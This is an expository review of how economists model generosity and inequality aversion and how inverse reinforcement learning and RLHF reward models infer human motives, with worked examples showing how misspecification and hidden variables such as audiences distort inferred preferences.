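The researchers built their list of formulas by switching 17 features on and off, such as an altruism term, separate terms for being ahead and behind, or curved instead of straight lines. This gave 526 distinct utility functions. The one with the best BIC was

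U = v(x − x′)^c + w(y − y′)^d − a·max(y − x, 0)^e − b·max(x − y, 0)^e

Here x′ and y′ are the two people's payoffs in the alternative option, v and w are the weights on one's own payoff and the other person's, and c, d and e are exponents that bend the lines. The last two terms, from Fehr and Schmidt's model, represent the dislike of being behind and the dislike of being ahead.

All the classic models did much worse. Andreoni and Miller's came 255th, Charness and Rabin's 268th, Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd and Ockenfels and Bolton's 454th. Stanley and colleagues conclude that economists have relied on too few formulas and too few kinds of choice.

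This ranking depends heavily on how one counts parameters. The researchers fitted separate parameter values for each participant, but in the ranking they counted only seven parameters for the winning model. Later in the paper they calculate a separate BIC for each participant, and the winning model's scores add up to about 9,600, compared with 5,113 in the ranking. Miettinen's team, by contrast, counted a new set of parameters for each of their four groups.

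Penalising extra parameters too lightly favours complicated formulas. A useless parameter, fitted separately to each of 73 people, typically lowers −2 ln L by about 73 points because it can match a little of each person's noise, but the ranking adds a penalty of less than 9 points for it.

The published scores imply about 94 usable responses per participant. If every participant's parameters count, the BIC penalty for each parameter in the formula should be 73 × ln 94, or about 332 points, and the AIC penalty should be 146. The table applies these penalties to the best formula of each size.

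| Best formula with | −2 ln L | BIC as published | BIC, charging for every participant | AIC, charging for every participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parameter (selfish, with a curve) | 6,548 | 6,557 | 6,880 | 6,694 |
| 2 parameters (altruism, with a curve) | 5,864 | 5,882 | 6,528 | 6,156 |
| 3 parameters (inequality aversion, with a curve) | 5,529 | 5,555 | 6,525 | 5,967 |
| 4 parameters (altruism and one inequality term, with a curve) | 5,315 | 5,350 | 6,642 | 5,899 |
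| 7 parameters (the published winner) | 5,051 | 5,113 | 7,374 | 6,073 |

The earlier winner has a much worse recalculated BIC than the two best formulas, which are almost tied. Those two are closely related to the old rival explanations, altruism and inequality aversion. A four-parameter formula that contains both motives has the best recalculated AIC.

Even this recount may penalize fitted values too lightly, because the researchers fitted each participant's choices and predictions separately, which doubles the number of values. Penalizing both sets would put the two-parameter altruism formula clearly ahead, at about 6,990 against 7,217 for inequality aversion. However, a method that assumed people's parameters come from a common distribution would apply a smaller penalty than the recount does, so these figures don't settle which formula is right. Testing each formula on choices not used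 to fit it would give better evidence.

Even after the recount, the classic formulas in their original form would still score worse than the winning seven-parameter model. Andreoni and Miller's would score about 7,610 and Fehr and Schmidt's about 7,880. The versions that catch up allow a curve, and the altruism formula also allows a negative weight on the other person's payoff.

Stanley and colleagues ran a model recovery test in which they simulated 73 people who followed the winning formula, then put the data through the same comparison of 526 candidates. The correct formula consistently came first when each simulated person played more than 76 games. This is useful evidence that the fitting software works and that the choices can distinguish the formulas. But a selection rule biased toward complicated formulas will also pass a test in which the true formula is complicated. To detect that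 bias, researchers would have to simulate people who follow a two- or three-parameter formula and check whether a larger one wins.

The researchers also checked how well they could recover each person's parameters if they had the right formula. With 60 choices per simulated person, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.97 for the one-parameter formula and 0.63 for the seven-parameter one. In the larger formula, the correlation was 0.86 for the weight on the other person's payoff, 0.60 for dislike of being ahead, and below 0.4 for two of the exponents. An observer with the right formula would therefore still know only roughly what a particular person was like.

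One formula may not suit everybody. When the researchers allowed two, the second formula, which measures payoffs as gains and losses relative to the middle value of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 participants better. The overall fit improved only slightly, since the first formula already achieved 95% of the fit possible with a separate best formula for each participant.

### The same people, described two ways

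Stanley and colleagues report that participants who put a positive weight on both payoffs valued their own about nine times as much as the other person's. This ratio alone doesn't show that their altruism was very weak, because the formula also contains a dislike of being ahead, which leads to much the same behaviour as altruism whenever the other person has less.

However, combining the terms gives almost exactly the weights that Charness and Rabin found more than 20 years earlier. Across all participants, v averages 0.679, w averages 0.047, a averages 0.015 and b averages 0.256. If we ignore the exponents and collect the terms in x and y, these averages correspond to an α of about 0.04 and a β of about 0.42.

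The number for "altruism" therefore means little without the rest of the formula. If a value learner put the nine-to-one ratio into a model with no inequality term, it would predict far too little giving to people who have less.

### Predicting one game from another

A formula that describes one set of choices may fail in the next situation. In an early attempt to test this, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) used results from ultimatum games to choose a mix of four types of people, then asked whether the same mix could explain behavior in four other games.

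In his pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Shaked (2005) attacked that test. He argued, in part, that the data could not identify how a person's dislike of being behind relates to their dislike of being ahead. A responder who is offered less than half reveals something about the first, and a proposer reveals something about the second, but the data did not show how the same person acted in both roles.

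He also showed how much one arbitrary number could matter. In one of the other games, a single proposer made an offer to five competing responders. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that the proposer will get nearly everything if at least one responder is selfish and the proposer's own dislike of being ahead, b, is below 5/6. If 30% of people are selfish, the chance of at least one selfish responder is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, which is close to the figure of about 80% that experimenters had observed.

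But the prediction also depends on b. Proposers who offer half in an ultimatum game reveal only that their b is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt assigned these people, 40% of the population, a b of 0.6. A value of 0.84 would have fitted the ultimatum data just as well, but it would have lowered the predicted share to 0.6 × 83%, or 50%. The prediction therefore matched the second game partly because Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6, which the ultimatum data could not justify.

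Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the episode as a case study to call for higher standards. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed their mix of types to 60% selfish and 40% strongly inequality averse in three later papers on employment contracts.

In *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had called the original test "rather crude" and had never claimed that a unique mix of types could be inferred from ultimatum games. They had reduced four types to two because the mathematics was otherwise very tedious, and had used the same two in all three contract papers. They also argued that a theory can be useful without describing everyone. In one contract experiment, their theory predicted an average effort of 5.4, close to the observed 5.2, but an average bonus of 6.2, well below the observed 10.4.

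Eckel and Gintis (2009) also defended Fehr and Schmidt in *Blaming the Messenger* and called the critique deeply flawed. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked wrote that neither reply had disputed any of their facts.

Shaked seems right that the original test was too loose to count as a successful prediction. That does not make inequality aversion false, and he said he was not trying to show it was. Fehr and Schmidt have a good point that their critics' preferred explanation, social norms, could fit any result unless someone specifies the norm in advance.

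Both sides lacked data on the same people in different games. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann collected it by having one group of people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They estimated how much each person disliked being behind and being ahead, then used these estimates to predict what that person would do in the other games. The model predicted the group's choices with some success, but did less well for individuals. It seemed to capture different motives in different games, and people who were strongly affected by one motive were often not strongly affected by another.

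A model can correctly predict how many people make each choice but be wrong about which people make them. Suppose 40 of 100 people reject low offers and 40 share in a second game, and a model predicts that the same 40 do both. Both totals would be correct even if only 16 people did both, the overlap expected by chance. Correct totals may be enough for an economist who wants to predict contributions to a public good, but they are not enough for a value learner that serves one particular person.

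Mistaken beliefs explain some of the inconsistency. Miettinen and colleagues point out that inequality-averse people who know how others really behave should be reluctant to cooperate first, yet people who return cooperation are also more likely to cooperate first. When the researchers used each student's own beliefs, the model predicted this pattern. To use a person's preferences in one game to predict their choices in another, an observer may therefore need to know what the person expects in each.

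### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez tested whether people's choices in the standard games explain their generosity outside them. Participants played several of the games, later had real opportunities to help or donate, and reported how generously they had behaved in the past. Their choices in the games poorly explained both what they did when given those opportunities and the past behaviour they reported.

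Weak correlations do not necessarily mean that people lack stable preferences. One decision in a game and one decision to help a stranger are both noisy measures of character, and noise hides the relationship between them. The correlation one expects to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the observed correlation will be only about 0.19. Combining several decisions of each kind would bring it closer to 0.5. But the low figure is the relevant one for predicting a single act of generosity from a single game.

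Other studies have found that games do predict behaviour. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier found a moderate correlation between what students in Zurich gave in a laboratory donation experiment and what the same students gave to university funds when they registered each semester. Dean Karlan found that borrowers in Peru who returned more money in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans. In Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld found that forest user groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better.

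In each of these cases, the game closely resembled the behaviour it predicted: donations predicted other donations, repaying trust predicted repaying a loan, and cooperation over a common pot predicted cooperation over a common forest. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested games against less similar behaviour and found that they predicted it less well. It is probably safer to apply a measured preference to a similar situation than to treat it as a general level of kindness. Nunnari and Pozzi's different averages for bargaining and dictator games suggest that the same caution applies within the laboratory.

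### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

Better questions can make up for a shortage of data. A choice between keeping $5 and keeping $6 out of $10 does not help distinguish Ben, who dislikes inequality, from Clara, the altruist. A computer can search for questions that distinguish them much better.

The usual method is to calculate how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is correct. With two equally likely models, an answer that settled the matter would be worth one bit of information. Suppose Ben and Clara both choose with a precision of 1:

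| Question (own payoff, other's payoff) | Chance that Ben takes the first option | Chance that Clara does | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) or (6, 4) | 55% | 55% | 0 bits |
| (4, 4) or (4, 7) | 71% | 35% | 0.09 bits |
| (4, 4) or (4, 16) | 97% | 8% | 0.70 bits |

One answer to the last question is stronger evidence than several answers to the second. Both test the same motive, but mistakes are rarer when the stakes are larger.

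Stefano Balietti, Brennan Klein and Christoph Riedl made this kind of search practical for complicated games. They used an algorithm to search for promising designs and evaluated each one with a faster method. When they collected data from the algorithm's design and from designs that experts had favoured, they needed significantly less data with the algorithm's design to tell the rival models apart. Their game involved hidden information, not generosity, and the models made different assumptions about how people learn and reason. But the procedure works for any models that predict the probability of each choice.

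An algorithm of this kind can only separate the models on its list. If Anna gives because she wants to look generous, even a perfect set of questions for distinguishing altruism from inequality aversion will classify her as one or the other. The random payoffs that Stanley and colleagues used are less efficient at separating any particular pair of models, but they give researchers a better chance of noticing a pattern nobody expected. They don't help detect a motive like Anna's, which depends on who is watching.

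## How a value learner infers motives, and what a wrong model does to its answer

When two motives fit the same choices, an economist can design a question that separates them, but a value learner usually has only the behaviour it happens to observe. The standard method for inferring preferences from such data is inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores everything that can happen, and the system learns by trial and error to get high scores. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour.

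### From choices to a reward function

Take a learner that watches people divide money.

1. It records each situation and what the person did.
2. Its designers choose what the reward can depend on, such as the person's own payoff and the other person's.
3. They also choose a behavioural model, which links rewards to actions.
4. The learner guesses a weight for each payoff, works out how someone with those weights would behave, and compares the result with its records. If people gave away $2.50 on average and the model predicts $1, it raises the weight on the other person's payoff. It repeats this until the two match.
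5. It uses the finished reward function to predict choices in new situations, or to plan actions of its own.

Inferring preferences from behaviour can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. But a route planner, unlike a value learner, can be useful without knowing people's motives.

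Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three behavioural models that most work in the field uses. In the first, people always take the best action. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, they follow the logit rule, so they are more likely to take better actions but sometimes make mistakes. In the third, maximal causal entropy, they want high rewards but also keep their behaviour as random as they can. This model can represent someone who avoids plans that a single mistake would ruin, such as a traveller who chooses a slow direct train over a faster route with tight connections. For a single choice with no later consequences, the second and third models are the same.

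Rawat and Rust show that economists have studied sequences of choices since the 1980s with nearly the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning. The economists' models attribute the randomness in people's choices to influences that the person knows about and the researcher doesn't, whereas some versions of inverse reinforcement learning treat it as error.

### Two ways to get the wrong reward

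Many reward functions may fit the behaviour equally well. This problem, called partial identifiability, can occur even if the learner's model of behaviour is exactly right. The other problem is misspecification, which means that the model is wrong.

Partial identifiability is easiest to see in a sequence of actions. Suppose Nora pays $1 for a bus to a charity's office, donates, and goes home. Two reward functions might describe her:

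| | Taking the bus | Donating, then going home | Going home without donating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| Second reward function | 3 | 6 | −4 |

Under either function, the trip is worth 9 if she donates and −1 if she doesn't, so watching her repeat it can't tell us which function is right. Suppose the office closes and the bus takes her to a locked door. The first function predicts that she'll stay at home. The second predicts that she'll take the bus anyway, because the ride itself is worth 3.

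Researchers call the difference between the two functions potential shaping:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + d·E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(s)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and E is the average over what might happen next. Φ (phi) can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and d is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In Nora's case, Φ is 4 at the office and zero elsewhere, and d is 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that, under the entropy model, behaviour reveals the reward only up to such a shaping term.

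The ambiguity does no harm while Nora's surroundings stay the same, but it can do a lot of harm when they change. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot trained with a method that learns no transferable reward. When researchers disabled two of its legs, it failed completely, while a robot whose reward did transfer learned to crawl. Rawat and Rust also report a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Economists do something similar when they change the price of giving.

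Motives are harder to infer in games, because what one player does depends on the other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that watching one fixed pair of strategies can leave a player's reward undetermined. Sometimes the learner can't even reliably predict that player's best response to a new strategy from the other player.

A wrong model of how people decide is harder to notice, because the learner may still produce a single clear answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if people don't follow the assumed model, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be theirs.

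### Preferences or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't avoid this by working out the behavioural model from the same data without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. Her behaviour is p(R). They assume the learner knows this behaviour perfectly, so it has nothing left to observe.

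Every reward function then fits, because some planner will always turn it into the behaviour in question. If Anna always splits $10 equally, all of these are possible:

- She wants exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She hates equal splits, and always picks the option she likes least.
- She has no preferences, and splits equally by reflex.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any complete explanation must reproduce Anna's behaviour, and these three explanations add very little to a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account would also need to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

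Favouring simpler explanations doesn't separate a realistic account from its reverse either. In the reversed account, she wants the opposite of what she really wants, but her planner also chooses actions that work against those wants, so her behaviour is identical. Making both reversals takes almost no extra code.

Their mathematical results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. It is only a conjecture that a realistic account must be more complex than the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann cite in support the enormous detail in human biases and the long failure of philosophers and scientists to find a simple account of human rationality. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is troubling on its own because a system that acted on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what Anna wants.

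People do infer each other's wishes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think they can do this because they share assumptions about what humans want and how humans go wrong. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. The logit rule is one, although economists rarely describe it that way. It assumes that people are always more likely to choose the option they prefer, which rules out the possibility that Anna always does what she hates.

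The dispute over whether people contribute to computers out of confusion or habit seems to have the same form. A comprehension question helps only if we assume the answer reflects what the person believed while playing.

A learner can still estimate preferences and errors together if its designers restrict the kinds of error it considers. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, allow for five: discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating the last action, and occasional random lapses. They fitted this model to language models playing three cooperation games. The results from one game helped predict choices in the others, which is some evidence that the restrictions were reasonable. But they also had to assume what each player expected its partner to do.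 As they point out, cooperation may come from concern for the other player, hope of something in return, or a mistaken belief about how the other will behave.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

No simple model describes people exactly, so a designer needs to know how wrong a model can be before its answers become useless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this mathematically. Suppose the learner assumes model f but people really follow model g. Someone with reward R behaves as g(R), and the learner looks for a reward R′ that would produce the same behaviour under its own model, so that f(R′) = g(R). They call f robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. (They also require that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, that g never produces behaviour f rules out, and that f and g really differ.)

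Two reward functions can be equivalent by a stricter or a looser standard. Under the stricter standard, they rank all policies in the same order, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Under the looser standard, they only need to have the same best policies.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates under the strict standard | Errors it tolerates under the loose standard |
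|---|---|---|
| People always take the best action | None, and it can fail even when correct | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong level of precision, and nothing else | Any, if every action remains possible and the best actions are always the most likely |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and nothing else | Some others, with no simple description |

These results assume unlimited data, so collecting more wouldn't improve them. They favour the Boltzmann model over the assumption that people never err. But with any of the three models, the learner can get even the best policies wrong if it is mistaken about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to.

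Assuming the wrong precision is harmless when it only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows. Some economists' formulas don't allow this rescaling, including the two-weight formula, where the weights on the two payoffs must add up to one. Suppose someone splits $10 equally instead of keeping it all in 80% of choices. If the true precision is 1, then β, the weight on the other person's payoff, is about 0.64, but a learner that assumes a precision of 0.5 will estimate 0.78. With the true β, this person, when ahead, would give up $1 only if the other person gained at least 57 cents. The learner would put that threshold at 29 cents and so overestimate the person's generosity.

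The 2023 results treat two rewards as either equivalent or different, however small the difference, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between them. The measure ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. A model is ε-robust to an error if, under otherwise similar conditions, the inferred reward is never further than ε from the true one.

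For the Boltzmann and entropy models, they found an exact condition. The model tolerates an error if real people behave as the model's people would with slightly different rewards, no more than ε away from their own. The paper's other main results are mostly negative:

- No model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed behaviour is even slightly off.
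- A wrong discount factor, by however little, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5. So can a wrong account of what actions lead to.
- A wrong level of precision still does no harm.

A distance of 0.5 means that the two rewards, drawn as arrows, point about 60 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would make them unrelated.

The first result is often less serious than it sounds. One person who shares 51% of the time and another who shares 49% behave almost identically, but under the logit rule one slightly prefers sharing and the other slightly prefers keeping. The measure ignores the strength of a preference, so it counts the two as opposites. If a system makes one small decision for either person, confusing them does almost no harm. The mistake is more serious if the system consistently chooses whatever has the higher inferred reward, since it would then always share for one and never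 for the other.

Nora's bus trip shows how a small error about discounting can matter. Suppose the learner assumes that a reward one step later counts for 0.99 as much, and infers a reward function that adds 990 for reaching the office and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. At that discount the two cancel, because 0.99 × 1,000 is 990. If the true figure is 0.98, the penalty for leaving counts for only 980, so visiting the office earns a net bonus of 10, as much as the whole value of her donation.

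These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate accept that some could be avoided by limiting the rewards the learner can consider, provided the true reward is still among them. A formula with two weights cannot include imaginary credits of 990, and a single dictator game has no future rewards to discount. But such a limited set of rewards may well leave out the person's real motive. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a better behavioural model did reduce the error in the inferred reward.

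A more realistic danger in the study of generosity is that the learner makes wrong assumptions about what people think their actions will lead to. If a player contributes because she thinks it will make others contribute in the same round, she is pursuing profit, but a learner that assumes she understands the rules will infer generosity. Rawat and Rust say it is a strong assumption that people's beliefs match the facts. They describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances because servers obviously want to win. A player's motive in a public goods game is much less certain.

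People's understanding also changes as they play. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for modelling human error assume a person's policy stays fixed. Such a method could wrongly infer that a player who is working out the rules is becoming less generous.

### A person who gives when someone is watching

A made-up case shows how leaving out one influence distorts a value learner's answer. Oscar can keep $10 or split it equally with a stranger. He splits it in 80% of the choices other people can see and in 20% of his private choices. The learner has equal amounts of data from both settings but records only the payoffs.

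Keeping everything is worth 10(1 − β) to Oscar and an equal split is worth 5, so splitting is worth 10β − 5 more to him than keeping. He splits half the time in the learner's data, which under the logit rule means that this difference is zero. The learner therefore infers that β is 0.5 and Oscar is indifferent, but he is not indifferent in either setting.

More data of the same kind makes the learner more certain of this. After 100 choices, it will put β at 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.04, and after 10,000 the margin will be about 0.004. The estimate also depends on how often someone happened to be watching:

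| Share of choices that others could see | Equal splits in the combined data | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Half | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.40 |
| None | 20% | 0.36 |

Suppose the learner now records whether anyone was watching, and adds a term κ (kappa) to the value of splitting when they were. With a precision of 1, the private choices require

10β − 5 = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39

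so β is about 0.36. The watched choices require 10β − 5 + κ = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so κ is about 2.8. The new model fits much better. With 100 choices, its BIC is about 109, compared with 143 for the model without κ.

If Oscar's private choices show what he really wants, then under the loose standard from the 2023 paper, the learner could ignore an audience effect that didn't change his most likely choice. If an audience had raised his rate of splitting the money only from 20% to 40%, he would still have been more likely to keep it, and the learner would still have inferred that he prefers to keep it. At 80%, his most likely choice in public is the one he usually rejects in private.

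Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe a close medical parallel in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data leave out blood pressure, a standard learner may infer that B is better and that doctors err a quarter of the time.

Their method first finds the single reward that best fits the recorded data. Then, for each sequence of actions, it looks for the smallest adjustment that would make those actions look sensible. In a simulated navigation task, where a hidden variable told the agent to turn left or right, the standard method matched 67.9% of actions near the turning point and the adjusted one 99.6%. On real intensive-care data, they matched 63% and 89%. Some of this gain is automatic, because the method fits each adjustment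 to the same actions it is scored on. The size of the adjustment is more informative, because it grew when the researchers hid more of the relevant information and hardly changed when they hid variables that mattered little.

Applied to Oscar, such a method could reveal that something is missing from the data, but not that the missing thing is an audience or why an audience matters to him. The value of 2.8 for κ doesn't explain why it matters either. Oscar may want to look generous. He may follow a norm of equal sharing that he thinks applies only in public, where breaking it carries a penalty of 2.8. Or he may care more about other people when he is being watched, with a β of 0.64 in public and 0.36 in private. All three explanations give the same probability for every choice in the data.

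Doubling the money separates the third explanation from the other two, if κ stays the same:

| Explanation | Splits $10, watched | Splits $10, private | Splits $20, watched | Splits $20, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to look generous (κ = 2.8) | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Follows a norm that applies in public (cost of 2.8) | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Cares more when watched | 80% | 20% | 94% | 6% |

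Changing the stake does not separate the first two explanations. Telling them apart would require changing the norm without changing the audience, or the reverse.

Even a learner that had settled this could not tell what Oscar wants. He may want to keep the money and act against his wishes when an audience pressures him, or he may want to share and give in to temptation when nobody is looking. These two accounts have opposite rewards and different planners, and both can fit the 80% and the 20% exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss audiences, but their result seems to apply directly, which would mean the learner can't work out from Oscar's choices alone which ones are mistakes.

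### Motives that depend on beliefs

A learner whose reward depends only on payoffs can't explain why responders rejected the same (8, 2) offer more often when the proposer could have split the money equally. Its designers can fix this case by adding the proposer's alternatives to the description of the situation, just as they can add whether anyone was watching.

A value learner doesn't see people's beliefs, so different motives can explain the same choices. Suppose Paula always gives a stranger $4 out of $10. She may be an altruist who wants the stranger to have 40% of the money. Or she may be guilt averse, with a sensitivity to guilt of 2 and a belief that strangers expect $4. If an assistant has to decide whether to make a gift on her behalf that the stranger will never hear about, an altruistic Paula would want it to give $4, and a guilt-averse Paula would want it to give nothing.

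*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that in cases like this, where two possible worlds produce exactly the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. This is because the probabilities of choosing the two actions can't add up to more than one, so at least one of those probabilities is a half or less. More records don't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds. A reliable statement from Paula could help, and so could an experiment or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds.

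That proposition isn't about generosity, and none of the misspecification theorems deals with social preferences. It's therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that more data of the same kind can't correct a payoff-only learner when the real motive is reciprocity, guilt or image concern. If beliefs and audiences vary but the learner doesn't record them, it will average over them, as it did with Oscar. If they never vary, it may have no evidence that they matter.

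Ordinary data are also weak because people partly choose the situations in which others observe them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar problem with chatbots. Medical experts ask specialised questions and like answers full of jargon, so a system may learn that such questions call for jargon, even though only the experts want it. Likewise, when reluctant sharers avoid people who ask for money, a learner sees them answer only a biased sample of requests. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) proves that if the options people face can depend on their preferences, any set of choice data is consistent with everyone always choosing what they like best. The data still rule out some mixtures of preferences, but they cannot test whether people are choosing rationally.

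Image concern creates one more problem, which better records wouldn't solve. Oscar's κ of 2.8 depends partly on what observers infer from his gifts. If everyone knew that an assistant was making his donations automatically, observers would infer much less about him from each gift. A learner that had estimated κ perfectly from his past choices would then overestimate what the next gift was worth to him.

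## What present AI systems assume about human generosity

Few AI systems in use contain anything like α, β or κ. A chatbot has no formula for why people give, so we have to infer its assumptions from how developers train it and from what it predicts. Some researchers working on self-driving cars have written down such a formula.

### A car that estimates selfishness

In 2019 Wilko Schwarting and colleagues published a driving system that estimated how selfish the drivers around it were. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses concern for others as an angle, φ. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the usual formula:

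U = cos(φ)·U(self) + sin(φ)·U(other)

At 0° a driver cares only about their own progress, at 45° about both drivers equally, and at 90° only about the other driver. According to *RACE-SM* (2024), the 2019 system combined this measure with game theory to control the car and to estimate what human drivers intended.

Suppose Tess slows down and another driver merges ahead of her. She loses 2 seconds and the other driver saves 5. Under the formula, she does this only if tan φ is above 2/5, so her angle must be above about 22°. A car that relied on this estimate would predict similar favours from her later. But Tess may have slowed because she was afraid of a collision, was following a local custom of letting one car in, or was looking at her phone.

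The formula also gives the other driver the same weight whether Tess is ahead or behind. It is therefore an altruism model with α equal to β (about 0.29 at 22°), and no angle can represent inequality aversion.

*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) later objected that work in the field often made restrictive assumptions about human drivers' social preferences, and proposed making the autonomous cars altruistic instead. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) also proposed altruistic cars, because human drivers' angles are unknown. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) still modeled human drivers' angles, but combined them with separate weights for each driver's personal aims. The review *Social Interactions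 for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also describes models in which drivers copy the cars around them, which is another possible reason Tess slowed down.

### One score behind every comparison

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

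P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. This is the logit rule with a precision of 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces its use here to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who based it on an older rule for how people choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the model can accommodate an unreliable rater. There is one underlying score for each answer, and ratings that go against it count as noise.

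This does not account for a rater's reasons. Suppose a user asks whether he has to give to a colleague's charity collection. One answer says that he can politely refuse, and the other urges him to give $20. Rosa, a rater, thinks the first answer is better by 1 point, but she would feel awkward approving of stinginess, and this counts 2 points against choosing it. She therefore chooses the second answer 73% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than the first.

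Another rater might choose the second answer just as often because she is thinking of the people the charity helps, and a third might do so because she believes everyone ought to contribute to office collections. Their ratings would be identical to Rosa's, but they would probably disagree with her about what a chatbot should say to someone deciding in private.

Rosa is invented, and politeness may influence real raters less. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters make judgments under instructions, cultural influences and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

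Reward models can also hide disagreement between raters. If half of them always prefer the first answer and half always prefer the second, the model gives both the same score, just as it would if no rater had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers can't reveal the mix of preferences among raters, and that researchers need rankings of at least three. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training formula can then act as a hidden social welfare function, which means it determines how much each group's preferences count, though nobody may have chosen this deliberately.

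### Predicting how much people give

We can test a chatbot's assumptions more directly by asking it what people will do. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) collected the instructions for 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. They gave each set to a chatbot and asked it to estimate how 1,000 people in the country where the experiment was run would choose.

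In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% of the money on average. GPT-4 predicted 42.4% and overestimated giving in 74 of the games. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did much worse and often misinterpreted the task. Estimates of average giving depend on which studies are included, and Engel's meta-analysis of 616 dictator games found 28.3%.

For 41 of the experiments, the researchers could also compare the whole distribution of gifts:

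| Gift | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted peaks at these three amounts but got their sizes wrong. It predicted too many people giving everything, which raises its predicted average by about 13 percentage points, and too few equal splits, which lowers it by about 5. Under fixed weights, someone who gives everything must have an α above 1/2, so a value learner that treated these predictions as accurate would greatly overestimate how much people care about strangers who are already better off than they are.

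The researchers also tested games in which dictators could take money from the recipient. GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give and that equal splits would become less common. However, it predicted a mean transfer of 0.176 to the recipient, but the actual mean was −0.167, meaning that dictators took more than they gave overall.

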